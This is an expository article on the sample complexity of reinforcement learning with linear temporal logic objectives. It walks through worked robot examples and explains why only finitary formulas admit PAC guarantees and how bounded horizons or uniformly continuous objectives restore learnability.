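# Learnability limits and sample complexity of temporal logic objectives in reinforcement learning

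## What would it mean to learn a temporal logic objective with a guarantee?

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. An agent acts in an environment whose behaviour it does not know at first, observes the results, and adjusts how it acts to do well at a stated objective. Usually the objective is a reward function, which gives a number for each state, and the agent tries to maximise the total. Linear temporal logic (LTL) lets the designer state the objective as a formula instead, such as "eventually reach the goal and never touch water", and the agent tries to maximise the probability that the formula is true. *Efficient Normalization of Linear Temporal Logic* (Esparza, Rubio and Sickert, 2023) traces the logic to Amir Pnueli, who brought it into computer science in the late 1970s to specify and verify concurrent programs and received the 1996 Turing Award for it.

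Researchers in reinforcement learning turned to LTL largely because good rewards are hard to choose. *On the Learnability of General Reinforcement-learning Objectives* (Yang, 2025) gives the example of a robot on a slippery grid that should reach a flag without stepping in water. The designer can reward reaching the flag and penalize each water tile, but the robot takes a shortcut through the water if the penalty is too small and may never leave its starting tile if the penalty is too large, since it cannot slip while it stays put. The range of penalties that work also depends on the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, and a designer who does not know how slippery the grid is cannot tell where that range lies. The LTL formula for the same task, F goal ∧ G ¬water, has no numbers to tune. However, stating a task clearly does not guarantee that an agent can learn to do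 it, and such guarantees do exist for some reward objectives.

### The environment and the policy

A simpler example is a robot that moves among only three tiles: a dock, a flag and a patch of water. It starts at the dock and has two actions, *wait* and *cross*. At the dock, *wait* keeps it where it is, while *cross* takes it to the flag with probability 0.9 and into the water with probability 0.1. From the flag, either action brings it back to the dock. Once in the water, it is stuck for good.

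This is a Markov decision process (MDP): a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, an initial state, and a transition function that gives the probabilities of the next state for each state and action. A labelling function maps each state to the set of atomic propositions true there. Here, each tile is labelled with its own name. Because formulas refer only to propositions, the same formula can be the objective in many environments, each with its own labelling.

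A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In its most general form, it maps the whole history so far to a probability distribution over actions. A memoryless policy looks only at the current state, which is enough for discounted rewards but often not for temporal tasks. Suppose the robot must reach the flag and never enter the water. Under a memoryless policy that never crosses, the robot never reaches the flag. If the policy crosses with any positive probability, the robot will keep returning to the dock and crossing again, and the chance of n dry crossings in a row is 0.9ⁿ, which tends to zero. Every memoryless policy therefore fails with probability 1. With one bit of memory, a policy can cross if the flag is still unvisited and wait otherwise. This policy succeeds with probability 0.9, which is the best possible because every successful run contains at least one crossing. Forejt, Kwiatkowska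 and colleagues, in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, describe finite-memory policies by a finite set of modes, a rule that updates the mode after each step, and a rule that picks an action from the mode and the current state.

Under a fixed policy, the probability that a run begins with a particular finite sequence of states and actions is the product of the probabilities along the sequence. These products determine a unique probability measure over infinite runs. The policy's satisfaction probability is the measure of the runs that make the formula true. The agent should maximise this probability instead of expected total reward.

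### Formulas about infinite runs

An LTL formula is true or false of a whole infinite run. It combines atomic propositions with ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and the temporal operators. X φ is true of a run if φ is true of the run that starts one step later. φ U ψ, "φ until ψ", is true if ψ holds at some step and φ holds at every step before it. F φ, "eventually φ", abbreviates true U φ. G φ, "always φ", abbreviates ¬F ¬φ. Operators can be nested. F G dock is true if the robot never leaves the dock from some step on, and G F flag is true if it visits the flag infinitely often. LTL cannot express some simple requests, such as Yang's example, "reach the goal and then retrace your steps".

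Formulas differ greatly in how much of a run one must see before knowing whether it satisfies them. Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, classified them on this basis. Given a set of finite sequences designated as good, a safety property requires all of an infinite run's prefixes (its finite beginnings) to be good, a guarantee property at least one, a recurrence property infinitely many, and a persistence property all but finitely many. Combining safety and guarantee properties with "and" and "or" gives the obligation class. Combining recurrence and persistence properties in the same way gives the reactivity class, which contains every property that LTL can express. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, add one more class at the bottom, the finitary formulas, which can always be decided from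 the first H steps of a run for some fixed H.

| Class | Condition on prefixes | Formula for the robot | Best satisfaction probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finitary | The prefix of length H decides | ¬water ∧ X ¬water | 1 |
| Guarantee | At least one is good | F flag | 0.9 |
| Safety | All are good | G ¬water | 1 |
| Obligation | Combination of safety and guarantee | F flag ∧ G ¬water | 0.9 |
| Persistence | All but finitely many are good | F G dock | 1 |
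| Recurrence | Infinitely many are good | G F flag | 0 |
| Reactivity | Combination of recurrence and persistence | G F flag ∨ F G dock | 1 |

The recurrence row has a zero for the same reason the memoryless policies fail. A robot that keeps visiting the flag must keep crossing, and it eventually slips.

Finitary formulas belong to both the safety and guarantee classes, which both lie inside obligation. Obligation lies inside both persistence and recurrence, and reactivity contains all the other classes. *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (2026) still uses this scheme, with a language in which the designer writes a property of finite runs and then states which prefixes must have it.

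The important distinction for learning is between finitary formulas and all others. The formula a ∧ X a, "a now and at the next step", is finitary because the first two steps of any run fix its truth. If a run satisfies F a, some finite prefix establishes this, but there is no bound on how long that prefix may be. If a run violates F a, the violation can't be detected at any finite step, because a could still occur later. A single step without a refutes G a, but no finite prefix can confirm it. For G F a, no finite prefix can confirm or refute the formula.

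Manna and Pnueli use "finitary property" to mean a set of finite sequences, which is what their construction starts from. Spot, a software library for temporal logic and automata, instead describes the bottom class as the safety properties that are also guarantee properties. These are exactly the formulas that can be decided within a fixed horizon H. If a formula is both a guarantee and a safety property, every run has a finite prefix that proves whether the run satisfies or violates it. The prefixes that don't yet decide the formula form a tree, in which each prefix branches into its one-step extensions. Each node has finitely many branches because there are finitely many possible labels, and no path is infinite because every run is eventually decided. Such a tree is finite, so H can be any number larger than its depth.

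Adding a deadline to "eventually" thus makes it finitary. Yang's "reach the goal within 15 steps without stepping on water" is finitary, but the same task without the 15-step limit is not. Time bounds make formulas longer, however. Yang and colleagues point out that "a holds for 100 steps" takes a conjunction of 100 terms in plain LTL.

### From formula to automaton to reachability

Automata supply the memory that a temporal task needs. An omega-automaton moves among finitely many states as it reads an infinite sequence of labels, and accepts or rejects the sequence according to which states it visits infinitely often. The simplest version, the Büchi automaton, accepts if it visits some accepting state infinitely often. Parity and Rabin automata use more elaborate conditions of the same kind. The omega-regular objectives are those that finite automata can recognise in this way. Every LTL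 formula defines one, but some omega-regular objectives have no LTL formula.

Three automaton states are enough for F flag ∧ G ¬water: *pending*, *done* and *failed*. The automaton starts in *pending* and moves to *done* when the robot first reaches the flag. If the robot ever enters the water, the automaton moves to *failed* and stays there. Only *done* is accepting.

The product MDP runs the environment and the automaton together. Each state pairs an environment state with an automaton state. The transition probabilities come from the environment, and the labels determine how the automaton state changes. The robot's product has four reachable states: (dock, pending), (flag, done), (dock, done) and (water, failed). Because the dock appears twice, a memoryless policy on the product can cross in (dock, pending) and wait in (dock, done), which is the one-bit policy from before. Perez, Somenzi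 and Trivedi (2023) note in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* that a learner can build the product as it goes, without knowing any transition probability, because it only needs to update the automaton state after each observed step.

If the automaton is nondeterministic, its choices become extra actions in the product, and the product preserves the best satisfaction probability only if the automaton is "good for MDPs". Deterministic automata always are, but they can be very large. Esparza and colleagues report that translating LTL into deterministic omega-automata has a doubly exponential blowup in the worst case, and that this bound is tight. Once the product is built and the probabilities are known, computing an optimal policy for a Büchi, parity or Rabin condition takes time polynomial in the size of the product.

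An end component is a set of states, together with some of the actions available in each, such that none of those actions can lead out of the set and the agent can use them to get from any state in the set to any other. An agent inside one can therefore choose to stay forever. In the robot's product, (dock, done) with *wait* is an end component, and so is (water, failed). The states (dock, done) and (flag, done) with *cross* do not form one, because crossing can end in the water. Under any policy, the states and actions that recur infinitely often in a run form an end component with probability 1. Since acceptance depends only on what recurs infinitely often, whether a run succeeds depends on which end component it settles in.

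This turns an objective about infinite behaviour into one about arriving somewhere. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, set out the general recipe, which dates from the 1990s:

1. Express the objective as a parity condition, which is possible for every omega-regular objective, and find the set W of states from which some policy succeeds with probability 1.
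2. Compute the highest probability of reaching W from the initial state. That number is the best satisfaction probability for the original objective.

For the robot, W consists of (dock, done) and (flag, done), because from either state it can wait at the dock forever. The best probability of reaching W from (dock, pending) is 0.9, which matches the direct calculation.

W depends only on the MDP's graph, meaning which transitions have nonzero probability, and not on the size of those probabilities. If the robot slipped three times in ten instead of once, W would stay the same and only the value would drop, to 0.7. Step 1 is therefore graph search, and all the arithmetic is in step 2. This is why so much of the theory concentrates on reachability objectives, which require visiting a target set at least once, with no time limit. Because there is no time limit, the reduction ends in a guarantee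 formula rather than a finitary one, so it does not shorten the horizon. It also assumes the graph is known, but a learner has yet to discover it. Palasamudram and colleagues point to 2020 work by Hahn and co-authors that converts LTL objectives to reachability in a form a learner can simulate without knowing the MDP.

### The PAC guarantee

A learner that sees only samples can always be unlucky. It may cross ten times, never slip, and conclude that crossing is safe. No sensible guarantee can rule this out, so the standard one makes two allowances. "Probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced for classification and later researchers adapted to MDPs, requires that after N observed transitions the learner outputs a policy for which

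Pr(value of the learned policy ≥ best achievable value − ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

The user picks ε > 0 and δ between 0 and 1, and the learner must work for any such choice. The tolerance ε is the "approximately" part of the guarantee. With ε = 0.05, the robot's policy must succeed with probability at least 0.85, because the best possible is 0.9. The confidence parameter δ is the "probably" part, and it bounds the chance that unrepresentative training samples lead to a policy that misses even this relaxed target. Satisfaction probability describes runs of the finished policy, while δ describes the randomness of the training that produced it. The target is relative to the best achievable policy, so if that policy satisfies the formula 30% of the time, a policy that fails on 70% of its runs is optimal.

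Yang and colleagues also require N to grow at most polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of states and the number of actions, with constants that may depend on the formula. A formula is PAC-learnable if a single algorithm meets these conditions in every MDP and under every labelling.

Everything turns on the order of the quantifiers in that last sentence. Compare two promises about the robot:

- For every slip probability, some number of trials is enough.
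- Some number of trials is enough for every slip probability.

A PAC guarantee requires a number of samples N that depends only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, so that N is fixed before anyone knows which environment the robot is in. A guarantee that lets N depend on the slip probability is much weaker and of little help in practice, because the robot has to learn that probability and nobody could say when training may stop. Yang's thesis makes the requirement explicit by defining the sample bound as a function C(1/ε, 1/δ, |S|, |A|), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The transition probabilities are not arguments of C because they are unknown. Yang requires C only to be finite, not polynomial, but even so, the finitary formulas are the only LTL formulas that have such a guarantee.

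How the learner may gather its N samples matters too. With a generative model, it can choose any state and action and receive a random next state, as in a software simulator that can start from anywhere. In reinforcement learning, it can only continue from the state it has just reached or reset to the initial state, as when an engineer carries a physical robot back to its dock. Resets matter because the value of a temporal objective concerns runs from the initial state, and without them the three-tile robot would learn nothing more about the flag after its first slip. Any learner that works with resets also works with a generative model, which can imitate the same runs, so a proof that no learner can succeed with a generative model covers reinforcement learning as well. The term "simulator" is used in different ways, and the one in Palasamudram and colleagues allows only runs and resets.

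The PAC standard is demanding, but algorithms can meet it for familiar objectives. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, gives the best possible rate for total reward over a fixed horizon of H steps as |S|·|A|·H³/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors. With three states, two actions, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is 600,000 episodes before constants. That is a large number for such a small problem, but computing it doesn't require knowing how slippery the crossing is. Discounted reward has a guarantee of the same kind, with 1/(1 − γ) in place of the horizon, where γ is the discount factor.

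This holds for both objectives because small errors in the transition probabilities cause only small errors in the value, a property that Perez and colleagues single out. If the robot gets a reward of 1 at each visit to the flag, with γ = 0.9, and crosses whenever it can, the discounted total is about 4.74 when crossing never fails and about 4.71 when one crossing in a thousand ends in the water. For the formula G F flag, the same change lowers the best satisfaction probability from 1 to 0, because it removes an end component from the graph. Average reward per step over an infinite run is just as sensitive, though it involves no logic, and it also has no PAC guarantee without further assumptions about the environment.

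## Why can no finite number of samples guarantee success for "eventually" or "always"?

A rare slip can destroy the value of G F flag, but one example does not prove that every learner must fail. Several groups had reported slow learning on objectives without a time limit, and in 2017 Michael Littman and co-authors described an environment that makes one such objective intractable. Yang and colleagues then proved that an LTL formula has a PAC guarantee only if it is finitary. The core of their proof is a pair of environments with three states each.

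### Two environments that look the same from the dock

Suppose the robot starts at its dock again, now with two new actions, *left* and *right*. In environment M₁, *left* takes it to the flag with probability p, and *right* takes it into the water with probability p. With probability 1 − p, either action leaves it at the dock. In M₂, the two actions swap effects. The robot can't leave the water, and this time it can't leave the flag either, so it leaves the dock at most once. The learner knows neither p nor which environment it faces.

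For the objective F flag, always choosing *left* is a perfect policy in M₁, and always choosing *right* is a perfect policy in M₂. Under these policies, the robot can only leave the dock for the flag. The probability that it is still at the dock after n steps is (1 − p)ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows, so it eventually reaches the flag with probability 1. The best satisfaction probability is therefore 1 in both environments, whether p is 0.1 or one in a billion.

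No policy does well in both. Take any policy, with as much memory and randomness as you like, and let cᵢ be the probability that it chooses *left* at step i, given that the robot is still at the dock. Up to that point the robot has seen nothing but the dock, and each of its earlier choices had the same chance of leaving it there, so cᵢ is the same number in M₁ and M₂. The robot leaves at exactly step i with probability p(1 − p)ⁱ⁻¹. In M₁ it reaches the flag if it chose *left* at that step, and in M₂ if it chose *right*. Summing over i = 1, 2, 3, … gives

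value in M₁ = Σ p(1 − p)ⁱ⁻¹ cᵢ

value in M₂ = Σ p(1 − p)ⁱ⁻¹ (1 − cᵢ).

Adding the two lines cancels the cᵢ and leaves Σ p(1 − p)ⁱ⁻¹, the probability that the robot leaves the dock at some step. This probability is 1, so any policy's two success probabilities sum to 1. A policy that always goes left has success probabilities of 1 and 0. One that alternates, starting with left, has about 0.53 and 0.47 when p = 0.1.

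An ε-optimal policy must succeed with probability at least 1 − ε. If ε is below 1/2, this probability is above 1/2, and no policy can achieve this in both environments. If ε = 1/2, a policy that tosses a fair coin at every step is good enough without any training, because it succeeds with probability 1/2 in each environment. But a PAC learner can't rely on that policy, because it has to work for every ε the user picks.

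### How many samples it takes to tell them apart

Suppose the learner finishes training without seeing an exit, so every move it sampled from the dock ended at the dock. Such data are equally probable in M₁ and M₂, because the two environments differ only in where the exits lead. The learner's output depends only on its data and possibly its own coin tosses, so without an exit it produces each policy with the same probability in both environments. If it produces a policy that suits M₁ 70% of the time, it produces one that suits M₂ at most 30% of the time. In at least one of the two environments, its chance of being right is therefore at most 1/2.

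The lower bound on the number of samples N follows in four steps:

1. The chance that N samples contain no exit is at least (1 − p)ᴺ.
2. In the worse of the two environments, the learner therefore fails with probability at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ.
3. A PAC guarantee allows a failure probability of at most δ, so (1 − p)ᴺ ≤ 2δ.
4. Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because log(1 − p) is negative, gives N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

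The bound is exact for this pair of environments. Suppose a learner samples N moves from the dock and bases its choice of *left* or *right* on the first exit it sees. If it sees none, it tosses a fair coin once and keeps that choice permanently. This learner fails with probability exactly ½(1 − p)ᴺ in each environment, so it needs no more samples than the bound requires.

| Exit probability p | Samples needed for δ = 0.1 | Samples needed for δ = 0.01 |
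|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | 38 |
| 0.01 | 161 | 390 |
| 0.001 | 1,609 | 3,911 |
| 0.000001 | about 1.6 million | about 3.9 million |

Cutting the permitted failure rate δ from 10% to 1% multiplies the number of samples by only about 2.4. The rarity of the exit has a larger effect. For small p, the bound is close to ln(1/(2δ))/p, so making the exit ten times rarer requires about ten times as many samples, and p can be arbitrarily small.

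This rules out a PAC guarantee because the learner must fix N before it knows p. Suppose N is one million and p is one in ten million. The learner then sees no exit in about 90% of training runs, and in one of the two environments it fails at least 45% of the time. As p shrinks further, the failure rate approaches that of a blind guess. The environments always have three states and two actions, so for given ε and δ a PAC bound is a single number of samples, and for any such number, some p is small enough to make it insufficient.

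An event with a probability of one in a billion matters here because the robot has no deadline. If the robot had only 15 steps to reach the flag and p were 0.001, even the perfect policy would succeed just 1.5% of the time, so choosing the wrong action would lower the probability of success by at most 0.015. Without a deadline, the robot keeps trying until it leaves the dock, so the right action succeeds with probability 1 and the wrong one with probability 0, however small p is. The proof relies on training being finite while the run that decides success is infinite, so it doesn't apply to finitary formulas, which do have a PAC guarantee.

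A generative model doesn't help. The flag and the water behave identically in M₁ and M₂, so only samples that start at the dock are useful. The calculation already assumes the best case, in which all N samples start there.

Telling the learner that it faces one of these two environments would not help either, because the proof relies on no other uncertainty. Even a learner that knew p would need just as many samples, although it could work out in advance how many. But a learner that knew the graph, meaning which transitions are possible, could tell the two environments apart without any samples, because only M₁ has a transition from the dock to the flag under *left*.

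### From "eventually" to every other non-finitary formula

The same two environments give the same lower bound for G ¬water. A robot that leaves the dock avoids the water exactly when it reaches the flag. The two formulas differ only on the run that stays at the dock forever, which satisfies G ¬water but not F flag and has probability zero. Every policy therefore has the same probability of satisfying G ¬water as of satisfying F flag.

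To extend the bound to an arbitrary formula, one needs labels for the three places such that waiting at the dock never settles the formula, while the exit always does. Yang and colleagues call the pattern that makes this possible an *uncommittable word*. A word here is a sequence of labels, as an automaton would read them off a run. Take an infinite word that satisfies the formula and has the form u v v v …, where u and v are finite words. It is uncommittable if there are finite words x and y such that the formula is false of

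u, then i copies of v, then x, then y forever

for every number i. There is a mirror-image definition for a word that violates the formula, in which switching to x and y makes the formula true.

For G a, let u be empty, let v be the single label a, and let x and y both be the single label ¬a. The word a a a … satisfies the formula, but any finite number of a's followed by ¬a violates it.

A finitary formula has no uncommittable word. Once u and the copies of v fill the first H steps, no choice of x and y can change whether the formula is true.

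An uncommittable word gives a pair of environments, M₁ and M₂. In both, the robot first walks through a chain of states whose labels spell u, then goes round a loop whose labels spell v. At the end of each lap it picks *left* or *right*, and with probability p it exits. One exit leads to a loop that spells v forever, and the other to a chain that spells x followed by a loop that spells y. M₁ and M₂ differ only in which action leads to which exit. The "flag" exit is the one to v if u v v v … satisfies the formula, and the one to x and y if it doesn't. In either case, a run that exits satisfies the formula exactly when it takes the "flag" exit, so the earlier calculation applies. The number of states depends on the lengths of u, v, x and y, which the formula determines, and it stays fixed as p goes to zero.

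For G a, this construction reproduces the original pair of environments. The dock and the flag are labeled a and the water is labeled ¬a, so a means "not in the water".

It remains to show that every non-finitary formula has an uncommittable word. In *Reinforcement Learning for General LTL Objectives Is Intractable*, a longer version of the same paper, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) find one using a deterministic Rabin automaton, which every LTL formula has. Its acceptance condition is a list of pairs of state sets, and it accepts a word if, for at least one pair, the run visits the first set only finitely often and the second infinitely often. A cycle is a path that returns to its starting state. It is accepting if repeating it forever would meet the acceptance condition, and rejecting otherwise.

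Suppose first that the formula is not a guarantee formula, meaning that some words satisfy it without any finite prefix ever proving so. The claim is that its automaton has an accepting cycle, reachable from the initial state, from which a path leads on to a rejecting cycle. If there were no such cycle, one of two things would have to be true:

- The automaton has no reachable accepting cycle at all. Then no word satisfies the formula, so it is equivalent to "false", which is finitary and hence a guarantee formula after all.
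- It has reachable accepting cycles, but no path leads from them to a rejecting one. Then the automaton is certain to accept as soon as it enters an accepting cycle, and it must enter one to accept at all. Every satisfying word would therefore have a finite prefix that proves it, which again makes the formula a guarantee formula.

Both cases contradict the assumption, so the cycles exist. The labels on the path to the accepting cycle give u, and those around the cycle give v. The rejecting cycle gives x and y in the same way.

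For a formula that is not a safety formula, the same argument with "accepting" and "rejecting" exchanged gives an uncommittable word that violates the formula. The finitary formulas are exactly those that are both guarantee and safety formulas, so every other formula is either not a guarantee formula or not a safety formula, and therefore has an uncommittable word.

The automaton for G a, for example, has two states, *intact* and *broken*. It starts in *intact*, stays there as long as it reads a, and moves to *broken* for good at the first ¬a. Staying in *intact* is an accepting cycle, staying in *broken* is a rejecting cycle, and reading ¬a leads from the first to the second. No path leads back, so G a has no uncommittable word that violates it, but the proof needs only one uncommittable word, whether it satisfies or violates the formula. For F a, the path leads from a rejecting cycle to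 an accepting one, again with no path back. For G F a there are paths in both directions, since a run can always start or stop visiting a.

The method also produces less obvious hard environments. In the automaton for F flag ∧ G ¬water, staying in *done* is an accepting cycle, and a path leads from it to *failed*. This gives u = flag, v = dock and x = y = water. In the resulting environments, the robot starts on the flag, so it achieves the "eventually" half of its task immediately. It then moves to a dock from which one action leads, with probability p, to a second, permanent dock, and the other leads to the water. No fixed number of samples can guarantee that the robot learns to satisfy the "always" half.

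### A second proof, for safety alone

At about the same time, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no PAC algorithm exists for safety specifications. Their environments have one unsafe state and two that look safe. The agent can stay in the first of these two or move to the second, where it then remains. One of the two is perfectly safe, while the other moves the agent to the unsafe state with probability p at every step, and the learner has to find out which is which.

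Here too, each environment has a policy that stays safe with probability 1, but no policy is near-optimal in both. A policy that is ε-optimal when the first state is the safe one must stay there forever with probability at least 1 − ε, so when the first state is the one that leaks, the same policy ends in the unsafe state with probability at least 1 − ε.

The proof has to cover a different definition of sample complexity. Alur and colleagues let the learner output a new policy after every step and require that at most N policies in the whole infinite sequence fall short of ε-optimal. The learner can therefore make mistakes late, as long as their total is bounded in advance. They consider the first 2N + 1 policies and choose p so small that the probability of a leak in that time is at most 0.1. If N were 1,000, a p of one in 20,000 would be small enough.

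Suppose the learner runs in a third environment, where neither state leaks. It observes the same things there as it most likely would in either of the first two. At 90% confidence, the guarantee then implies that, with probability at least 0.8, most of the 2N + 1 policies suit the environment where the first state is safe. The same holds for the environment where the second state is safe. But no policy suits both, so these two events are mutually exclusive, and their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, let alone the 1.6 that the guarantee requires.

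Alur and colleagues show that no algorithm handles the whole class of safety specifications by giving a single specification that no algorithm can learn. Other safety formulas could still be learnable. Yang and colleagues build a hard pair for each formula, so they can place the boundary exactly at the finitary formulas. Their proof also allows a generative model, while Alur and colleagues consider only learners that follow runs and reset to the start.

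Alur and colleagues add that their proof adapts to reachability and also rules out PAC algorithms for average reward, because an average reward can encode a safety specification. They attribute the difficulty to a lack of *robustness*, by which they mean tolerance of small errors in the transition probabilities. Discounted reward is robust in this sense, and they also use robustness to show limits on which translations from logic to discounted reward can exist. For safety, they adapt an example from Littman and co-authors in which a policy that is optimal for the estimated environment succeeds with probability 0 in the true one, however small the error in the estimate.

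Their construction fairly represents the practical worry about "always". In the environments where the learner fails, training usually passes without a single violation, but the leaking state would also produce a violation-free record of that length.

### Fifteen algorithms on the hard environments

A lower bound concerns the worst case. To see whether ordinary algorithms encounter it, Yang and colleagues tested 15 that were available by 2021. Each combined one of five schemes for turning a formula into rewards on the product MDP with one of three standard learners: Q-learning, Double Q-learning and SARSA(λ). All three estimate from sampled steps how good each action is in each state.

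The first test used F flag in an environment like M₁. The researchers tried five values of p between 0.1 and 0.001, and 21 training lengths between 10 and 100,000 samples. For each combination, they estimated how often the algorithm produced a policy within ε = 0.1 of optimal, repeating the training until the estimate's standard deviation was at most 0.01. The second test used a grid in which the agent had to reach a goal without stepping on cells that would trap it forever. In this test, p was the probability that a move failed and left the agent in place.

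In the first test, the success rate at each value of p rose from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve with longer training, and smaller values of p needed more samples to reach a success rate of 0.9. Yang and colleagues report similar results for the other algorithms and for the grid. The grid was a much less demanding test because the chance that a move succeeded varied only by a factor of four, from 0.1 to 0.4, while p in the first environment varied by a factor of 100.

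Yang and colleagues write that the number of samples needed "grows exponentially" as p falls, and Yang repeats the phrase in the 2025 thesis. But their lower bound grows only in proportion to 1/p, and the design of their experiment suggests that kind of growth rather than exponential growth in 1/p. They chose the learning rates and exploration settings so that every algorithm would converge within 100,000 steps, and the shortest training length was 10 steps. The number of samples can therefore have grown by a factor of at most 10,000 while 1/p grew by a factor of 100, so overall it rose no faster than 1/p². If it had doubled each time 1/p increased by 10, it would have grown by a factor of more than 10²⁹.

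The spacing of the tests most likely explains the wording. Each value of p was about a third of the one before, so a count proportional to 1/p would roughly triple from one value to the next. This growth looks exponential when plotted against evenly spaced steps, but it is a power law in p. Under a power law, a task with exits ten times rarer would take perhaps ten or a hundred times as long to learn, which may still be feasible.

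In the experiment, standard algorithms show the dependence on p even at moderate values of p, so it is not limited to contrived learners. The experiment can't show how common such environments are, because the first test used an environment designed to be hard. The theorem also applies to newer algorithms, because it covers any procedure that turns samples into a policy.

### What a learner can still achieve in a single environment

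The theorem does not rule out learning F flag in M₁, or in any other fixed environment. In the experiment, every algorithm eventually learned it at every value of p. A learner could keep sampling from the dock until it sees an exit, at which point it knows the perfect policy. For any p above zero, this happens with probability 1 and takes 1/p samples on average, or 1,000 when p = 0.001.

After 10,000 samples without an exit, such a learner may be in M₁ or M₂ with a very small p, or in a third environment that the robot can never leave. In the third case every policy is equally good for F flag, so the learner could have stopped at once, but it cannot tell that it is in this case. A PAC guarantee would need a number of samples after which the learner may stop in all three environments, and the lower bound shows that no such number exists.

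Alur and colleagues distinguish the PAC guarantee from *convergence in the limit*, which requires only that the values of the learner's successive policies approach the best achievable value with probability 1. The two-environment argument does not rule out convergence in the limit, because this guarantee sets no bound on the number of samples, and the speed of convergence may depend on the unknown probabilities.

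A PAC guarantee also has to cover environments built to defeat the learner. Alur and colleagues observe that existing algorithms often learn temporal tasks well in practice, even in environments with continuous states, and suggest that realistic environments may have additional structure that makes learning possible. Yang and colleagues put more weight on the missing guarantee, which they consider unacceptable where a system's behaviour needs strong assurance, such as in traffic control, robotics and autonomous vehicles. These views are compatible, because a policy trained on a million samples may well be excellent even though the samples alone cannot guarantee that it is.

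For certification, the designer has to supply information from outside the data. In the two-environment example, knowing that p is at least 0.001 would be enough. With δ = 0.1, the learner could then stop after 1,609 samples in either environment.

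## Which objectives can be learned with a guarantee in every environment?

In the positive half of their theorem, Yang and colleagues show that a PAC guarantee is possible without outside information about the environment if, for some fixed H, the first H steps of a run always determine whether it satisfies the formula.

### Why a fixed horizon is enough

Suppose a learner has a generative model and samples every action in every state until its estimated probability for every set of next states is within ε/(2H) of the true one. Under any policy, each step then adds at most ε/(2H) to the difference between an event's probability in the estimated environment and in the true one, so over H steps the difference is at most ε/2. A finitary formula depends only on these H steps, so the learner knows every policy's satisfaction probability to within ε/2. If it picks the policy with the highest estimate,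 it loses at most ε, because the estimate may be ε/2 too high for that policy and ε/2 too low for the best one.

Estimates this accurate require on the order of |S|²·|A|·H²/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of how rare the rarest transition is. The learner may never see a transition with probability below ε/(2H), but a run of H steps will rarely contain it either. Without a horizon, the small errors accumulate, and in M₁ and M₂ they eventually determine the outcome.

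Yang and colleagues prove the result for ordinary reinforcement learning, where the learner can only follow runs and reset. They turn the formula into a reward:

1. Translate the formula into a finite automaton that reads the labels of a run and ends in an accepting or a rejecting state. The automaton has no cycles except at these final states, because a run could otherwise go round a cycle forever without a decision. H is the length of the longest path from the initial state to a final one.
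2. Form the product of this automaton and the environment.
3. Pay a reward of 1 for the transition into the accepting state and 0 for everything else. A run then earns 1 in total if it satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't, so a policy's expected total reward is its satisfaction probability.
4. Since no reward arrives after step H, give the product to a PAC algorithm for total reward over H steps.

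The formula X flag ∨ X X flag requires the robot to be at the flag after one move or two. Its automaton accepts if the second label is *flag*. Otherwise it reads a third label and accepts if that label is *flag*, or rejects if it is not. In M₁, always choosing *left* earns the reward with probability 1 − (1 − p)².

For step 4, Yang and colleagues use ORLC, an algorithm that Christoph Dann and co-authors published in 2019. If the automaton has |Q| states, the number of transitions that the learner has to observe is, up to logarithmic factors, at most

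(|S|·|Q|·|A|·H³/ε² + |S|²·|Q|²·|A|·H⁴/ε) · log(1/δ).

Doubling the horizon multiplies the first term by 8 and the second by 16. As the PAC definition requires, the transition probabilities are absent.

The factor |Q| can be enormous, because the number of automaton states is doubly exponential in the length of the formula in the worst case. For example, 2^(2ⁿ) already exceeds four billion at n = 5. Many useful formulas need far fewer states, and a deadline of 100 steps needs little more than a counter. The bound also overstates the number of samples needed, because it treats the whole product as unknown. The learner knows the automaton, so an environment transition observed while the automaton is in one state is equally informative for all the other automaton states. This is why the count for the generative model had no automaton factor. A large automaton still requires more memory and computing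 time.

### Deadlines in the formula or in the episode

Bounded LTL makes finitary objectives easier to write by attaching a time limit to each operator. F≤15 flag means "reach the flag within 15 steps", and G≤100 ¬water means "stay out of the water for 100 steps". David Henriques and co-authors used this logic for reinforcement learning in 2012. Every bounded formula is equivalent to a finitary LTL formula, usually a much longer one, so it has the same guarantee.

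A short formula can have a long horizon. The limits of nested operators add up, so G≤100 F≤15 flag has a horizon of 115 steps. Replacing the 100 with 1,000,000 adds only four digits to the formula but makes the horizon thousands of times longer. The sample bound is polynomial in the horizon H, but it may be exponential in the number of digits used to write the limits.

An episodic task limits the length of the run instead of putting a time limit in the formula. In 2019, Kishor Jothimurugan, Rajeev Alur and Osbert Bastani designed a task language in which every run ends after H steps. The task is finitary whether the environment or the designer sets the limit, a difference Yang regards as only conceptual.

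However, a fixed ending can change what a formula means. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) points out that on runs of a fixed length, G F flag and F G flag become the same requirement, that the robot be at the flag at the last step. Being there at the last step satisfies G F flag because from every step the robot is "eventually" at the flag, and it satisfies F G flag because from the last step on the robot is "always" there. Time limits on the separate operators keep the two requirements apart. G≤100 F≤15 flag requires regular visits, while F≤15 G≤100 flag requires the robot to arrive within 15 steps and remain there for 100.

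### Objectives that depend little on the distant future

Discounted reward has a PAC guarantee even though no finite prefix fixes its exact value. Uniform continuity is a more general condition that covers both discounted reward and finitary formulas. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) treats an objective as a function that gives each infinite run a number. The objective is *uniformly continuous* if, for every ε > 0, there is a horizon H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have values within ε of each other. Every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable.

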